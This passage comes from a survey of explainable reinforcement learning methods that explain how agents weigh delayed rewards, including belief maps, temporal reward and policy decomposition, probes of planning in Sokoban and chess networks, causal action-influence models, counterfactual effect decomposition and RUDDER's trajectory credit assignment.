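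A rollout of the policy shows what happens when the agent acts, but it may not show which future events went into the agent's Q-value. The events in the rollout can differ from those reflected in the Q-value, for instance if the agent learned from a small set of unlucky games.

### Belief maps

Their remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, the agent keeps a belief map H(s, a), a table of how often it expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. After each step, it updates the map together with the Q-value:

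H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. As before, a⁺ is the best action in the next state s′. This is the Q-learning rule with a visit in place of the reward, so the map weights each piece of experience exactly as the Q-value does.

If you multiply each entry in the map by the reward for that state and action and add up the results, you get the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The sum equals the Q-value at the start, when both tables contain only zeros, and each update keeps them equal. If the map starts with random numbers instead, the sum may differ from the Q-value at first.

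In the room with the key, the map for taking the key would contain an entry of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 for opening the door. Multiplying this by the door's reward of 10 points gives a Q-value of 3.49. Picking up a coin worth 3.49 points would have the same Q-value, but its map would contain an entry of 1 for picking up the coin.

A belief map still doesn't clearly show when something happens. With discounting, an entry of 0.35 could mean that the agent is certain to open the door in ten steps, or that it has a 35% chance of opening it now. Yau and colleagues used no discounting (γ = 1) for blackjack and cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, so those entries don't depend on the delay at all.

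The blackjack experiment shows what belief maps can add to rollouts. It compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it gave too much weight to going bust after another card. A rollout uses the real odds of the game, so it would not show this error directly.

In Taxi, the map at first showed several routes overlaid, including the outward and return journeys. The map narrowed to a single shortest path as the taxi approached its goal. Yau and colleagues also compared the maps for the best and second-best actions in one state and found two different but equally good routes, which is an actual example of the ambiguity in their proof.

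These tables grow quickly. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a full set of belief maps has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the maps, but these predictions aren't guaranteed to be consistent because the networks start with random weights. They recommend the method mainly for small problems and suggest that larger ones might use concepts instead of states. A chess agent could then explain a move by predicting a pinned knight later in the game.

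### One prediction for each step

In 2024, Towers and colleagues took a different approach that works with Atari games. Temporal reward decomposition (TRD) predicts only rewards, not states, but keeps the predictions for different delays separate. For each action, the network has N + 1 outputs instead of one:

Qₖ(s, a) = γᵏ E[rₜ₊ₖ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Q_N(s, a) = the expected discounted sum of all rewards from step N onwards

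These outputs are the terms that sum to the ordinary Q-value, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

For the drone that chooses between four coins and a treasure chest, the predictions at γ = 0.95 are

coins: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], total 3.52

chest: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26], total 3.26

Since both paths pay 4 points, the drone prefers the coins only because it gets most of them sooner.

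Training needs a separate target for each output. Suppose the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, where a⁺ has the highest total. The targets are

- for the first output, r
- for output k, from 1 to N − 1, γ Qₖ₋₁(s′, a⁺)
- for the last output, γ [Q_N₋₁(s′, a⁺) + Q_N(s′, a⁺)]

A reward that is three steps away from the next state is four steps away from the current one, so each prediction moves one place to the right. When the drone takes its first step towards the coins, it earns a reward of 0 and arrives in a state with predictions [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. Multiplying these by 0.95, moving them one place to the right and putting the reward in front gives [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81].

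Towers and colleagues found that training the network only on the total, as in ordinary Q-learning, didn't produce the right predictions for each step. Different predictions for the steps can add up to the same total, so the error can be zero even when the timing is wrong.

Each output can predict the sum over a group of w steps, which covers a longer period with the same number of outputs. With two groups of two steps and a final output for the rest, the coins become [0.95, 1.76, 0.81] and the chest becomes [0, 0, 3.26]. Covering 30 steps takes 30 outputs with one step each or six with five steps each, plus the final output in either case. Larger groups hide more of the timing, because each output gives only the sum for its group.

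### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues retrained published DQN agents for three Atari games using a procedure called QDagger, rather than starting from scratch. The new network first learns from the original agent's stored experience, then plays the game itself, with an extra training term that keeps its choices close to the original agent's. Each run took about seven hours on a single graphics processor.

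They report final scores for one training run per game, with 25 separate steps:

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324.0 | 1,444.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433.0 | 2,756.0 |

The retrained agents scored 3% to 13% higher, but this doesn't show that TRD improves play, since they also had extra training. The learning curves, from three runs per setting, support the more modest claim that the added predictions do little harm. Increasing the number of outputs didn't visibly reduce performance, which surprised the researchers. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274.

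For their explanations, Towers and colleagues used agents that predict rewards for 40 separate steps, and they divided out the discount. DQN training clips rewards to between −1 and 1. In games where every clipped reward is 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.8 means the agent predicts an 80% chance of scoring at that step.

In one Space Invaders frame, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. Its predictions were confident for the first two, 6 and 15 steps ahead, but its prediction for the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In a Breakout frame, the agent expected a reward about every 15 steps. In Seaquest, its prediction was uncertain even for a reward around five steps away. Towers and colleagues couldn't tell whether more training would make such predictions sharper or whether the games are too random for that.

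Subtracting the predictions for two actions shows how the choice between them changes the timing of expected rewards. In another Seaquest frame, the agent predicted a reward for firing and a similar one slightly later for doing nothing, after which the predictions converged. The agent probably expected to fire within the next few steps anyway, so the choice changed when the reward was expected but had little lasting effect.

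### Separate maps for near and far rewards

Each output of a TRD network can have its own saliency map. Towers and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a Breakout frame to compare the maps for the predicted reward one step ahead (t+1) and 40 steps ahead (t+40). The t+1 map was centred on the ball, while the t+40 map gave more weight to the bricks than to the ball. Subtracting the first map from the second showed that the bricks had gained importance and the ball had lost it.

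This makes sense for the game because the ball's position determines whether it is about to hit a brick, while the remaining bricks affect what the agent can score later. A map of the ordinary Q-value would have merged the two patterns.

However, these maps illustrate chosen frames and are not a controlled test. Towers and colleagues show two more frames in their appendix. In the frame from the middle of an episode, the ball again matters more for the near reward. But in the frame from near the end of an episode, the t+40 map highlights the ball and the t+1 map does not. They say the reason for this reversal is unclear. The bricks are relatively more important for the distant reward in both frames.

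A controlled test would measure how much of each map's attribution falls on the ball and on the bricks, over many frames and several trained agents. It would also have to remove some bricks from the game. If the t+40 map correctly marks the bricks as important, removing some should change the predicted reward at that delay more than the prediction for the next step. Rollouts from the altered game could then show whether the actual rewards change in the same way.

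In the room with the key, separate gradient maps would show the key at step 10, the coin at step 0, and the berry at both steps with opposite signs. But Grad-CAM could miss the berry's later harm even with a separate map for that step, because it discards negative sums.

### Predicting events as well as rewards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, published in January 2025, generalises the idea from rewards to any outcome a user can define. The outcome might be one kind of reward or an event such as running out of fuel. For an event, the method predicts the probability that it happens at each future step, so a user can see what the agent is likely to encounter and when.

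The method (TPD) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate set of predictors. If o is the chosen outcome and F_h is its expected discounted total from now to step h, the predictors learn from the rule

F_h(s, a) ← F_h(s, a) + α [o + γ F_h₋₁(s′, a′) − F_h(s, a)]

where a′ is an action that the policy would take in s′, and F₋₁ is zero. The difference between two neighbouring totals, divided by the discount, gives the prediction for a single step:

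O_h(s, a) = [F_h(s, a) − F_h₋₁(s, a)] / γʰ

The predictors can learn from exploratory play even when the policy being explained never explores. They can therefore make predictions for actions the agent would reject, which a reader needs to compare those actions with the chosen one. The paper proves that the rule converges when the predictors are tables and the agent keeps trying every action in every state during exploration.

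The test used a version of Taxi with fuel. The taxi gets 10 points for picking up the passenger and 20 for dropping them off, loses 1 for each move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The following predictions start from two states that differ only by one unit of fuel.

| Event | Starting with 10 units | Starting with 9 units |
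|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | possible if there is early traffic | likely during steps 4–12 |
| Picking up the passenger | around steps 4–5 | around steps 18–23 |
| Dropping off the passenger | around steps 9–11 | around steps 23–29 |

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi heads straight for the passenger. With 9, it goes to the gas station first, and the drop-off comes about 15 steps later. A saliency map might highlight the fuel gauge in both states but wouldn't show this change of route.

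TPD can also break down expected reward by both time and type. Multiplying each event's probability by its reward shows what the taxi expects to gain or lose at each step. With 10 units of fuel, a possible penalty for running out appears at step 10. With 9 units, the taxi refuels, so it incurs more small penalties for moving but has a lower risk of failure. A designer who thought the 10-unit route too risky could increase the penalty for running out of fuel.

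Because the environment was small and its probabilities were known, the researchers could compute the correct predictions exactly. The errors were small when averaged over states and steps. For the actions the policy chose, the root mean squared error was about 0.02 or less for every event. The largest error in a probability was much higher, averaging between 0.12 and 0.28 over ten runs, depending on the event. For actions the policy rejected, it reached 0.78 for one event. The paper calls the explanations reliable, but comparisons with rejected actions could sometimes be badly wrong.

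Most of the errors were underestimates, because the predictors started at zero. The probability that the episode had ended was calculated as one minus the total probability of the other events, so it tended to be too high. The researchers therefore labelled it "terminated/unknown" in their charts.

### New agents, wrong predictions and short horizons

A TRD explanation applies to the retrained network, which is a new agent. This agent may play as well as the original, make similar choices and even have similar Q-values, but still expect its rewards at different times. If the original agent caused an accident, the retrained agent's predictions wouldn't establish what the original had expected.

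TPD avoids this problem by leaving the policy unchanged. Its predictors learn from what happens when the policy acts, so they forecast the agent's behaviour and its effects, but this forecast may differ from the one the agent's own network uses. TPD doesn't contradict the proof by Yau and colleagues, because it gathers new experience instead of trying to recover the future from the Q-values.

The predictions in a TRD network are closer to the agent's own expectations, because the agent uses their sum to act. They may still be wrong, and an error can spread from state to state because the network learns each distant prediction from the nearer prediction in the next state. Comparing total Q-values or game scores with those of the original agent doesn't show whether each individual prediction is right. A developer could check by comparing the reward predicted ten steps ahead with the reward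 the agent actually receives at that step, over many episodes.

Forty steps is also less than three seconds of play if each step covers four frames, as is usual for Atari agents. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 point at every step has a Q-value of 100, and 67 of those points come from the final output, which combines all rewards after the first 40 steps. If the door in the key example were 60 steps away, its reward would be in that output too, and the reader would again not know when to expect it.

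Grouping five steps in each output would extend the predictions to 200 steps and reduce the final output's share of the steady income to 13%. The reader would then know when a reward was due only to within five steps. Neither choice shows the events that lead to the reward. TPD can show some of them, but only if the user defined them beforehand.

A list of expected rewards may also be hard to use. User studies, such as *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), can test whether such explanations help people.

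### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The proof by Yau and colleagues doesn't consider a trained network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in the activations of an agent that nobody had trained to explain itself.

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers didn't give it an explicit model of how the game works. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

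Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given the game board instead, so the network had already computed much of this information.

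The predictions often formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its plans became more accurate during the extra computation. In some cases, the agent seemed to consider a short route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's direction vectors to the activations, so that the network represented the long route as its plan. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent then followed the long route. The random vectors served as a control.

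| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random vectors varied widely, but the probe vectors did clearly better in most comparisons. This is stronger evidence about delayed effects than a heat map can provide, because changing the plan changed where the agent went over a whole episode. Bush and colleagues had decided against saliency maps partly because interpreting them can be subjective, and they cite the experiments by Atrey and colleagues.

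Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan of the same kind of network without probes. Certain channels, which are grids of activations covering the board, each represent a direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values at obstacles remove paths that don't work.

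These channels also roughly indicate when a move will happen. Short-term channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, while long-term channels predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel represents the second crossing until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel does.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the agent needs this stored information by erasing what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. They found similar channels in four other networks trained separately.

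The plans in these studies consist of movements, so they can show that an agent is taking a box to a particular target, but not how much reward it expects there. The researchers also had to know what to look for, which is easier on a small grid than in a game with fewer clear landmarks. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of Sokoban network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

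### Look-ahead in a chess network

Evidence also comes from a much stronger player, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network the engine uses to choose moves. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they used the network alone, which takes one position as input and computes its output in a single pass. The network was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's search.

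They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. They then tested whether the network already represented the third move of the winning line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. A probe identified that move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

To test whether the information mattered, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered the position, for example by adding or removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the network's computation for the original. Doing this for the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest drop at any unrelated square averaged 0.55. The network was therefore using information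 about a later move to choose the first one.

The puzzles were selected to require look-ahead, so these results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this behavior depended strongly on the position.

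A network can also represent a plan that the agent doesn't follow. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network solved in an intermediate layer but got wrong in its final output. Using the same kinds of test as Jenner and colleagues, they found that the network still looked ahead to the winning continuation, and that this information still raised the probability of the correct first move.

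Later layers outweighed it. Most of the correct solutions involved sacrificing a piece, but the network's final layers increasingly favoured safe positions, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

Anyone who decoded only the winning line would have predicted the wrong move in all these positions. A researcher therefore has to check that the agent follows a decoded plan before using it to explain an action.

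## Can a causal model trace an action to a later reward?

A causal model includes the events between an action and a later reward as variables and specifies which of them affect which others. A reader can then follow the chain from taking the key, to holding it, to opening the door, to the treasure behind it. A forecast that a reward will come in ten steps omits these events, so it doesn't show how taking the key leads to the reward. But the causal model's chain can still leave out something important, or have little to do with why the agent acted.

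### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation computes one variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of sailors with scurvy. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. The equation for scurvy therefore contains vitamin C but not fruit, and the model's graph has an arrow from fruit to vitamin C and another from vitamin C to scurvy.

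An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value. To predict what would happen if every sailor had to eat fruit, a researcher sets the fruit variable to "yes" and recomputes the others. Looking only at the sailors who already eat fruit could give a different answer, because they may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Following the arrows from an action

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) added actions to such models. In its action influence model, every arrow belongs to an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. Variables with no outgoing arrows are the rewards. The main example is an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. The size of the agent's army depends on its barracks and supply depots,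 but only when the agent trains marines.

For the room with the key, the model could have three arrows:

| Action | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | key in the room | agent holds the key |
| Unlock the door | agent holds the key | door is open |
| Walk through | door is open | 10 points |

To answer "Why did the agent take the key?", the method starts from the variable that this action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches a reward. The complete explanation is the whole chain: the agent holds the key, the door opens, and the agent gets 10 points.

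Long chains are hard to read, so Madumal and colleagues shorten them. They keep the first variable as the immediate reason, the variables just before the reward as the goal, and the reward itself. They include the goal because a reward alone is only a number. The chain for the key is already this short. But if the key opened a cupboard, and a lever in the cupboard opened the door, the shortened explanation would leave out the cupboard. The reader would learn that the agent took the key to open the door, but not how the key helped open it.

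The method answers a "why not?" question by comparing the action taken with the alternative. In one StarCraft example, the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and it builds another depot. A user asks why it didn't build barracks. The method uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, which here include having three depots. It then compares the causal chains for the two actions and reports only the differences. The explanation is that the agent built a depot to increase its number of depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

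If the user asks why the agent didn't take the apple, the chains show that the key leads to the treasure and the apple to an immediate 3 points. They don't show why the agent prefers the treasure, because the arrows don't include durations or a discount factor. If the walk to the door were longer, the agent could take the apple instead, even though the chain from the key to the treasure would be the same. The user therefore also needs the Q-values to understand the choice.

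Madumal and colleagues draw the graph by hand and learn only the equations. While the agent trains, they store its experience and fit each equation by regression on the steps where the agent took the corresponding action. The equations only need to be accurate enough for explanations, so they can be much simpler than a full model of the game.

### Actions that make later actions possible

When the same group asked 30 people to explain what StarCraft agents were doing, people often mentioned something the agent would do later in their 240 answers. One person wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. For example, water from a storm freezes overnight, and the next day someone slips on the ice.

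*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds this pattern into its method through the distal action, the later action that depends most on the current one. In the room, the explanation would be that the agent takes the key so that it can unlock the door and reach the treasure.

A small recurrent neural network predicts the distal action from the agent's recent states and actions. The explanation includes the prediction only if the predicted action is on the current action's causal chain. The network learns from recorded games which action in a chain tends to come next. This doesn't establish that one action enables another, so the evidence for that still comes from the graph the researchers drew.

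The group also replaced the equations with a decision tree for explaining the agent's choices. The equations model the environment, so they can explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The tree learns to imitate the agent from recorded states and actions, and it has only as many end points as the agent has actions. The method gives the conditions on the path to an action as the reasons for it, after removing any that aren't on the action's causal chain. In one example, the path to building a supply depot requires four army units and one barracks. Only the army units are on the depot's chain, so the explanation leaves out the barracks.

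The method also uses the tree to answer "why not?" questions. It moves a value just past the threshold in the tree and checks whether the predicted action changes. For example, an agent with three barracks builds a depot, but the tree predicts that the agent would build barracks at 1.99 barracks. In whole numbers, the agent would have built more barracks if it had two or fewer.

The researchers compared the two methods by using each to predict the agent's next action in six environments. One method uses the equations to predict how much each action would change its variable, then picks the action with the largest predicted change. The other uses the tree to predict the action directly. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, using the best of three types of regression for the equations.

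| Environment | Number of actions | Equations | Small tree | Tree of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The small tree did better than the equations in every environment, though by less than a point in Lunar Lander. This is unsurprising, since the tree was trained on the agent's choices, while the equations were trained to predict the environment. The equations did worst in Bipedal Walker, where a robot learns to walk, because the robot's actions are continuous and the method can't handle them accurately.

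These percentages provide little evidence about the causal chains. The tree doesn't use the graph to make predictions, so a researcher could delete the arrow from the open door to the treasure without changing the tree's accuracy.

### Learning the graph from data

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't need the arrows of the causal graph to be drawn by hand. Given a list of variables, the method learns from the agent's experience which ones affect which others one step later.

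Correlation alone would produce too many arrows. In StarCraft, an agent builds more supply depots as the game goes on, so the number of depots rises with game time, but time doesn't cause the increase. The method draws an arrow from one variable to another only if the current value of the first helps predict the next value of the second when all the other current variables and the action are known. Once the current number of depots and the action are known, game time doesn't help predict the next number of depots. Yu and colleagues prove that this rule finds the correct graph if the next values of the variables are independent of one another, given the current state and action, and if no real influences cancel out in the data. The proof also assumes that the statistical tests make no errors, which can't be guaranteed with limited data.

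The resulting graph combines the effects of all actions. To separate them, the method trains a neural network for each variable, with attention weights that depend on the action. If a weight exceeds a threshold, the method keeps the corresponding arrow for that action. This produces an action influence model without having to learn a separate graph for each action, and works with continuous actions too.

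To explain an action, the method simulates the most likely next few steps, using the learned model to predict the environment and the agent's policy to choose later actions. If the agent has already taken those steps, the method can use the recorded states instead. It then copies the variables once for each step, connects the copies with the arrows that apply to the action at that step, and keeps every path from the present to a reward.

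One example comes from Build-Marine, a StarCraft task in which the agent earns 1 point for each marine it produces within 15 minutes. The agent builds supply depots, and the chain continues as follows:

- Immediately, the number of depots rises from 7 to 11 and the agent's money falls from 505 to 330.
- After two steps, the number of barracks rises from 1 to 3.
- After three steps, it rises to 6.
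- After four steps, the number of marines rises from 0 to 6, which earns 6 points.

This explanation includes the intermediate events and their timing, which a graph without dates can't provide. But it follows only the most likely path. If an action had a 10% chance of leading to a large penalty, that penalty might be a major reason to avoid the action and still not appear in the chain.

Yu and colleagues tested whether their method learns the right causal graph by building a small artificial environment whose graph they knew. The environment had five state variables, four possible actions and many misleading correlations. The method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using attention weights without first finding a causal graph. In Build-Marine, attention without the graph gave game time a weight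 of about 0.78 as an influence on the number of depots, which would lead to the absurd explanation that the agent got four depots because the clock stood at 140.

Training agents on the model's simulated experience tested the accuracy of the whole model less directly. A model with fewer arrows uses less information, and the paper proves that with well-trained equations, adding arrows can't make the expected predictions worse. In practice, agents trained with the causal model performed about as well across four environments as agents trained with two denser models. They learned faster than agents without a model in Cart-pole and one version of Lunar Lander, and they reached higher scores in Build-Marine. In the other version of Lunar Lander, the final scores were similar, but training was more stable. These results show that the model is good enough for training, but they don't measure the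 accuracy of individual chains.

### What would have happened after a different action?

Yu and colleagues can also replace the agent's action with another, simulate what follows and compare the two chains. This shows what is likely to happen after the alternative. Working out what would have happened in a specific past episode also requires keeping that episode's luck the same. As Deng and colleagues explain, a counterfactual keeps the noise from the real case and changes only the chosen variable.

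Data alone can't answer such questions. Suppose a red key opens a door half the time, and so does a blue one. An agent tries the red key and fails. If the cause is a lock that sometimes jams, the blue key would have failed too. If exactly one of the keys fits each day, the blue key would have worked. Both explanations predict the same success rates, so records of agents that tried one key each can't distinguish them.

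In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) deal with this by assuming that the noise terms are independent and restricting how they turn into outcomes. Observations can't disprove the restriction, because every environment of the kind they study has a model that satisfies it, but the estimated effects still depend on it.

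In the paper's main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis. At step 10, the clinician follows the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. The model estimates an 82% chance that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had given vasopressors instead.

That number combines two routes. The alternative changes the patient's condition directly, and it also changes what the clinician and the AI do later. To separate the routes, Triantafyllou and colleagues consider a mixed case. The original action stays in place, but everyone's later decisions are the ones they would have made after the alternative. If Y is the outcome that really occurred, Y_mixed the expected outcome in the mixed case and Y_alt the expected outcome after the alternative, then

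effect through later decisions = Y_mixed − Y

effect through the environment = Y_alt − Y_mixed

and the two add up to the total effect, Y_alt − Y. For the patient, later decisions account for 0.374 of the 0.82, or 45.6%, and changes in the patient's condition account for 0.446, or 54.4%.

The split is less clear-cut than these percentages suggest. In the room, suppose the agent took the apple and left through the exit. If it had taken the key, it would have gone to the door instead. Counting only the points from the treasure, there are four combinations:

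| First action | Later decisions | Points from the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | go to the exit | 0 |
| Apple | go to the door | 0 |
| Key | go to the exit | 0 |
| Key | go to the door | 10 |

The total effect of taking the key is 10. In the mixed case, the agent goes to the door without a key and gets nothing, so the formula attributes 0 to the later decisions and all 10 to the environment. But if we first gave the agent the key and then changed its later decisions, the decisions would get all 10. Both splits add up to 10, and the treasure requires both the key and the walk to the door. The percentages for the patient therefore also depend on the order Triantafyllou and colleagues chose.

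The method can divide each part further. It uses Shapley values to divide the effect of later decisions among the agents. It divides the environment's part among the states at different steps, according to how much the chance events at each step help to predict the effect. This could show when the crucial change happened, but it requires chance events, so it doesn't work in the room, where nothing is random.

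Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their method in the sepsis simulator and in a gridworld where a language model directs two agents trained by reinforcement learning.

### Paths missing from the graph

A chain can only include the variables and arrows in the model. If a designer doesn't know that the berry causes illness, the graph has no arrow from one to the other, and the explanation for eating the berry ends with its 1 point. Delayed effects are especially easy to miss, because a designer who watches the agent may not connect the illness with something it ate ten steps earlier. Saulières considers the hand-made causal model the main shortcoming of distal explanations.

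Madumal and colleagues reply that deciding which way the arrows in the causal graph should point is much easier than modelling the whole environment, and that researchers can check the arrows against data. *Distal Explanations* acknowledges that drawing these graphs by hand may not be feasible in larger environments.

Learning the arrows helps, but the agent's experience may lack the evidence for some of them. In Build-Marine, the method found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues say this is because the agent hadn't tried building enough workers during training to reveal the connection.

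Their continuous version of Lunar Lander has a similar gap. In 150,000 recorded steps from a trained agent, the method found no causes for the lander coming to rest. The researchers took this as a sign that resting wasn't an important consideration for the agent, but that doesn't follow from the missing arrows. The environment rewards coming to rest, so the agent may have learned to aim for it even if the recorded steps contained too few examples for the tests to detect its causes.

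The designer also still has to choose the variables. StarCraft's interface provides hundreds, which Yu and colleagues reduced to six. If the berry raises the level of a toxin in the agent's body and the illness follows ten steps later, the model needs a variable for the toxin. Without it, the state just before the illness contains no sign that the agent ate the berry, so a test that compares one step with the next can't find the connection. Saulières describes CauseOccam, a 2021 system that learns a sparse causal graph as its model of the environment. It finds its own variables in complex observations, but according to Yu and colleagues, it offers no insight into the agent's behaviour.

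### A true chain and the agent's reason

Even a complete and correct graph may not explain why the agent acted. The agent that learned to take the key in a room without a door, where the key itself gave a reward, also takes it in the room with the door. An action influence model of the second room correctly shows the chain from the key to the treasure, but the agent learned to take the key before it had encountered a door.

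The decision tree in *Distal Explanations* is a partial answer, since it describes the agent's choices instead of the environment. But like a saliency map of the policy, it can't distinguish this agent from one that behaves identically and learned to take the key because of the treasure. The tree shows which conditions predict an action, and the part of the explanation about later rewards still comes from the graph.

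Yu and colleagues have a stronger answer for agents that learn from the causal model's own simulations. The rewards in those simulations came through the same causal links that the explanation traces. In Build-Marine, this makes it more plausible that the agent builds depots because they make marines possible. However, the trained policy doesn't use the model when it acts, and it may have learned a simpler rule, such as building depots at certain times. The Lunar Lander explanation lacks this support because the researchers fitted that model to an agent they had already trained.

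Experiments on the trained agent can at least show what effects its behaviour has. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random change to each action before the agent carries it out. The agent then reacts to the consequences as it normally would, and they record the total reward. They use many such episodes to learn a single summary variable that explains how changes in the actions change the reward. For a certain class of systems, they prove that if a perfect summary exists, it is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

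They applied the method to a pendulum and to a robot that plays table tennis. The summary can show which movements matter and when in the episode, and it doesn't need a hand-drawn graph. But it explains only the total reward, so it doesn't separate early rewards from late ones. It also can't show whether the agent made a movement because of its effect on the reward.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) groups this method with action influence models and several others that work at the level of the environment or the policy. None of them imposes a causal structure on the concepts the network itself has learned.

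If a researcher removed the door from the room and the agent then took the apple, that would be good evidence that its choice depends on seeing the door. If the agent still took the key, it might never have learned about the treasure, or it might have learned about it in rooms that always had a door and so never needed to check for one. To tell which, the researcher would need to know how the agent was trained, or find a representation of the door inside its network and change it, as Bush and colleagues did with the plans of their Sokoban agent.

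## Can attribution across a whole trajectory find the steps that mattered?

Attribution across a trajectory starts after the episode ends and explains the return that was earned, whereas a saliency map explains a prediction about the future made from one picture. Its input is the full sequence of states and actions, and each step gets a score for its share of the return. The key and the door are both part of this input, even if they were never on the screen together.

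### Jumps in the predicted return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed a method of this kind to help agents learn from delayed rewards. They train an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, on finished episodes. The network reads an episode step by step and predicts the total return at every step. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

cₜ = g(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) − g(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

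where g is the network's prediction from everything up to that step.

Suppose that, in the room with the apple and the key, the agent takes the key in half the runs and earns 10 points, and takes the apple in the other half and earns 3. Without discounting, the best prediction before the choice is 6.5. Taking the key raises the prediction to 10, so that step gets a credit of 3.5. Taking the apple lowers it to 3, so that step gets −3.5. The walk and the door get no credit because the network already predicts 10 points when the agent sets off.

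These credits depend on what happened in the other runs:

| Runs the network learned from | Prediction before the choice | Credit for taking the key | Credit for opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half take the key, and all of these reach the door | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Half take the key, and four in five of these reach the door | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| All take the key and reach the door | 10 | 0 | 0 |

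In the second row, the agent gets lost on the way in some runs, so the prediction rises again when the door opens. In the last row, the network predicts 10 points from the beginning, so the key gets no credit, although the agent would lose 7 points by taking the apple. The method is therefore most informative about agents that are still exploring and least informative about a trained agent that always makes the same good choice.

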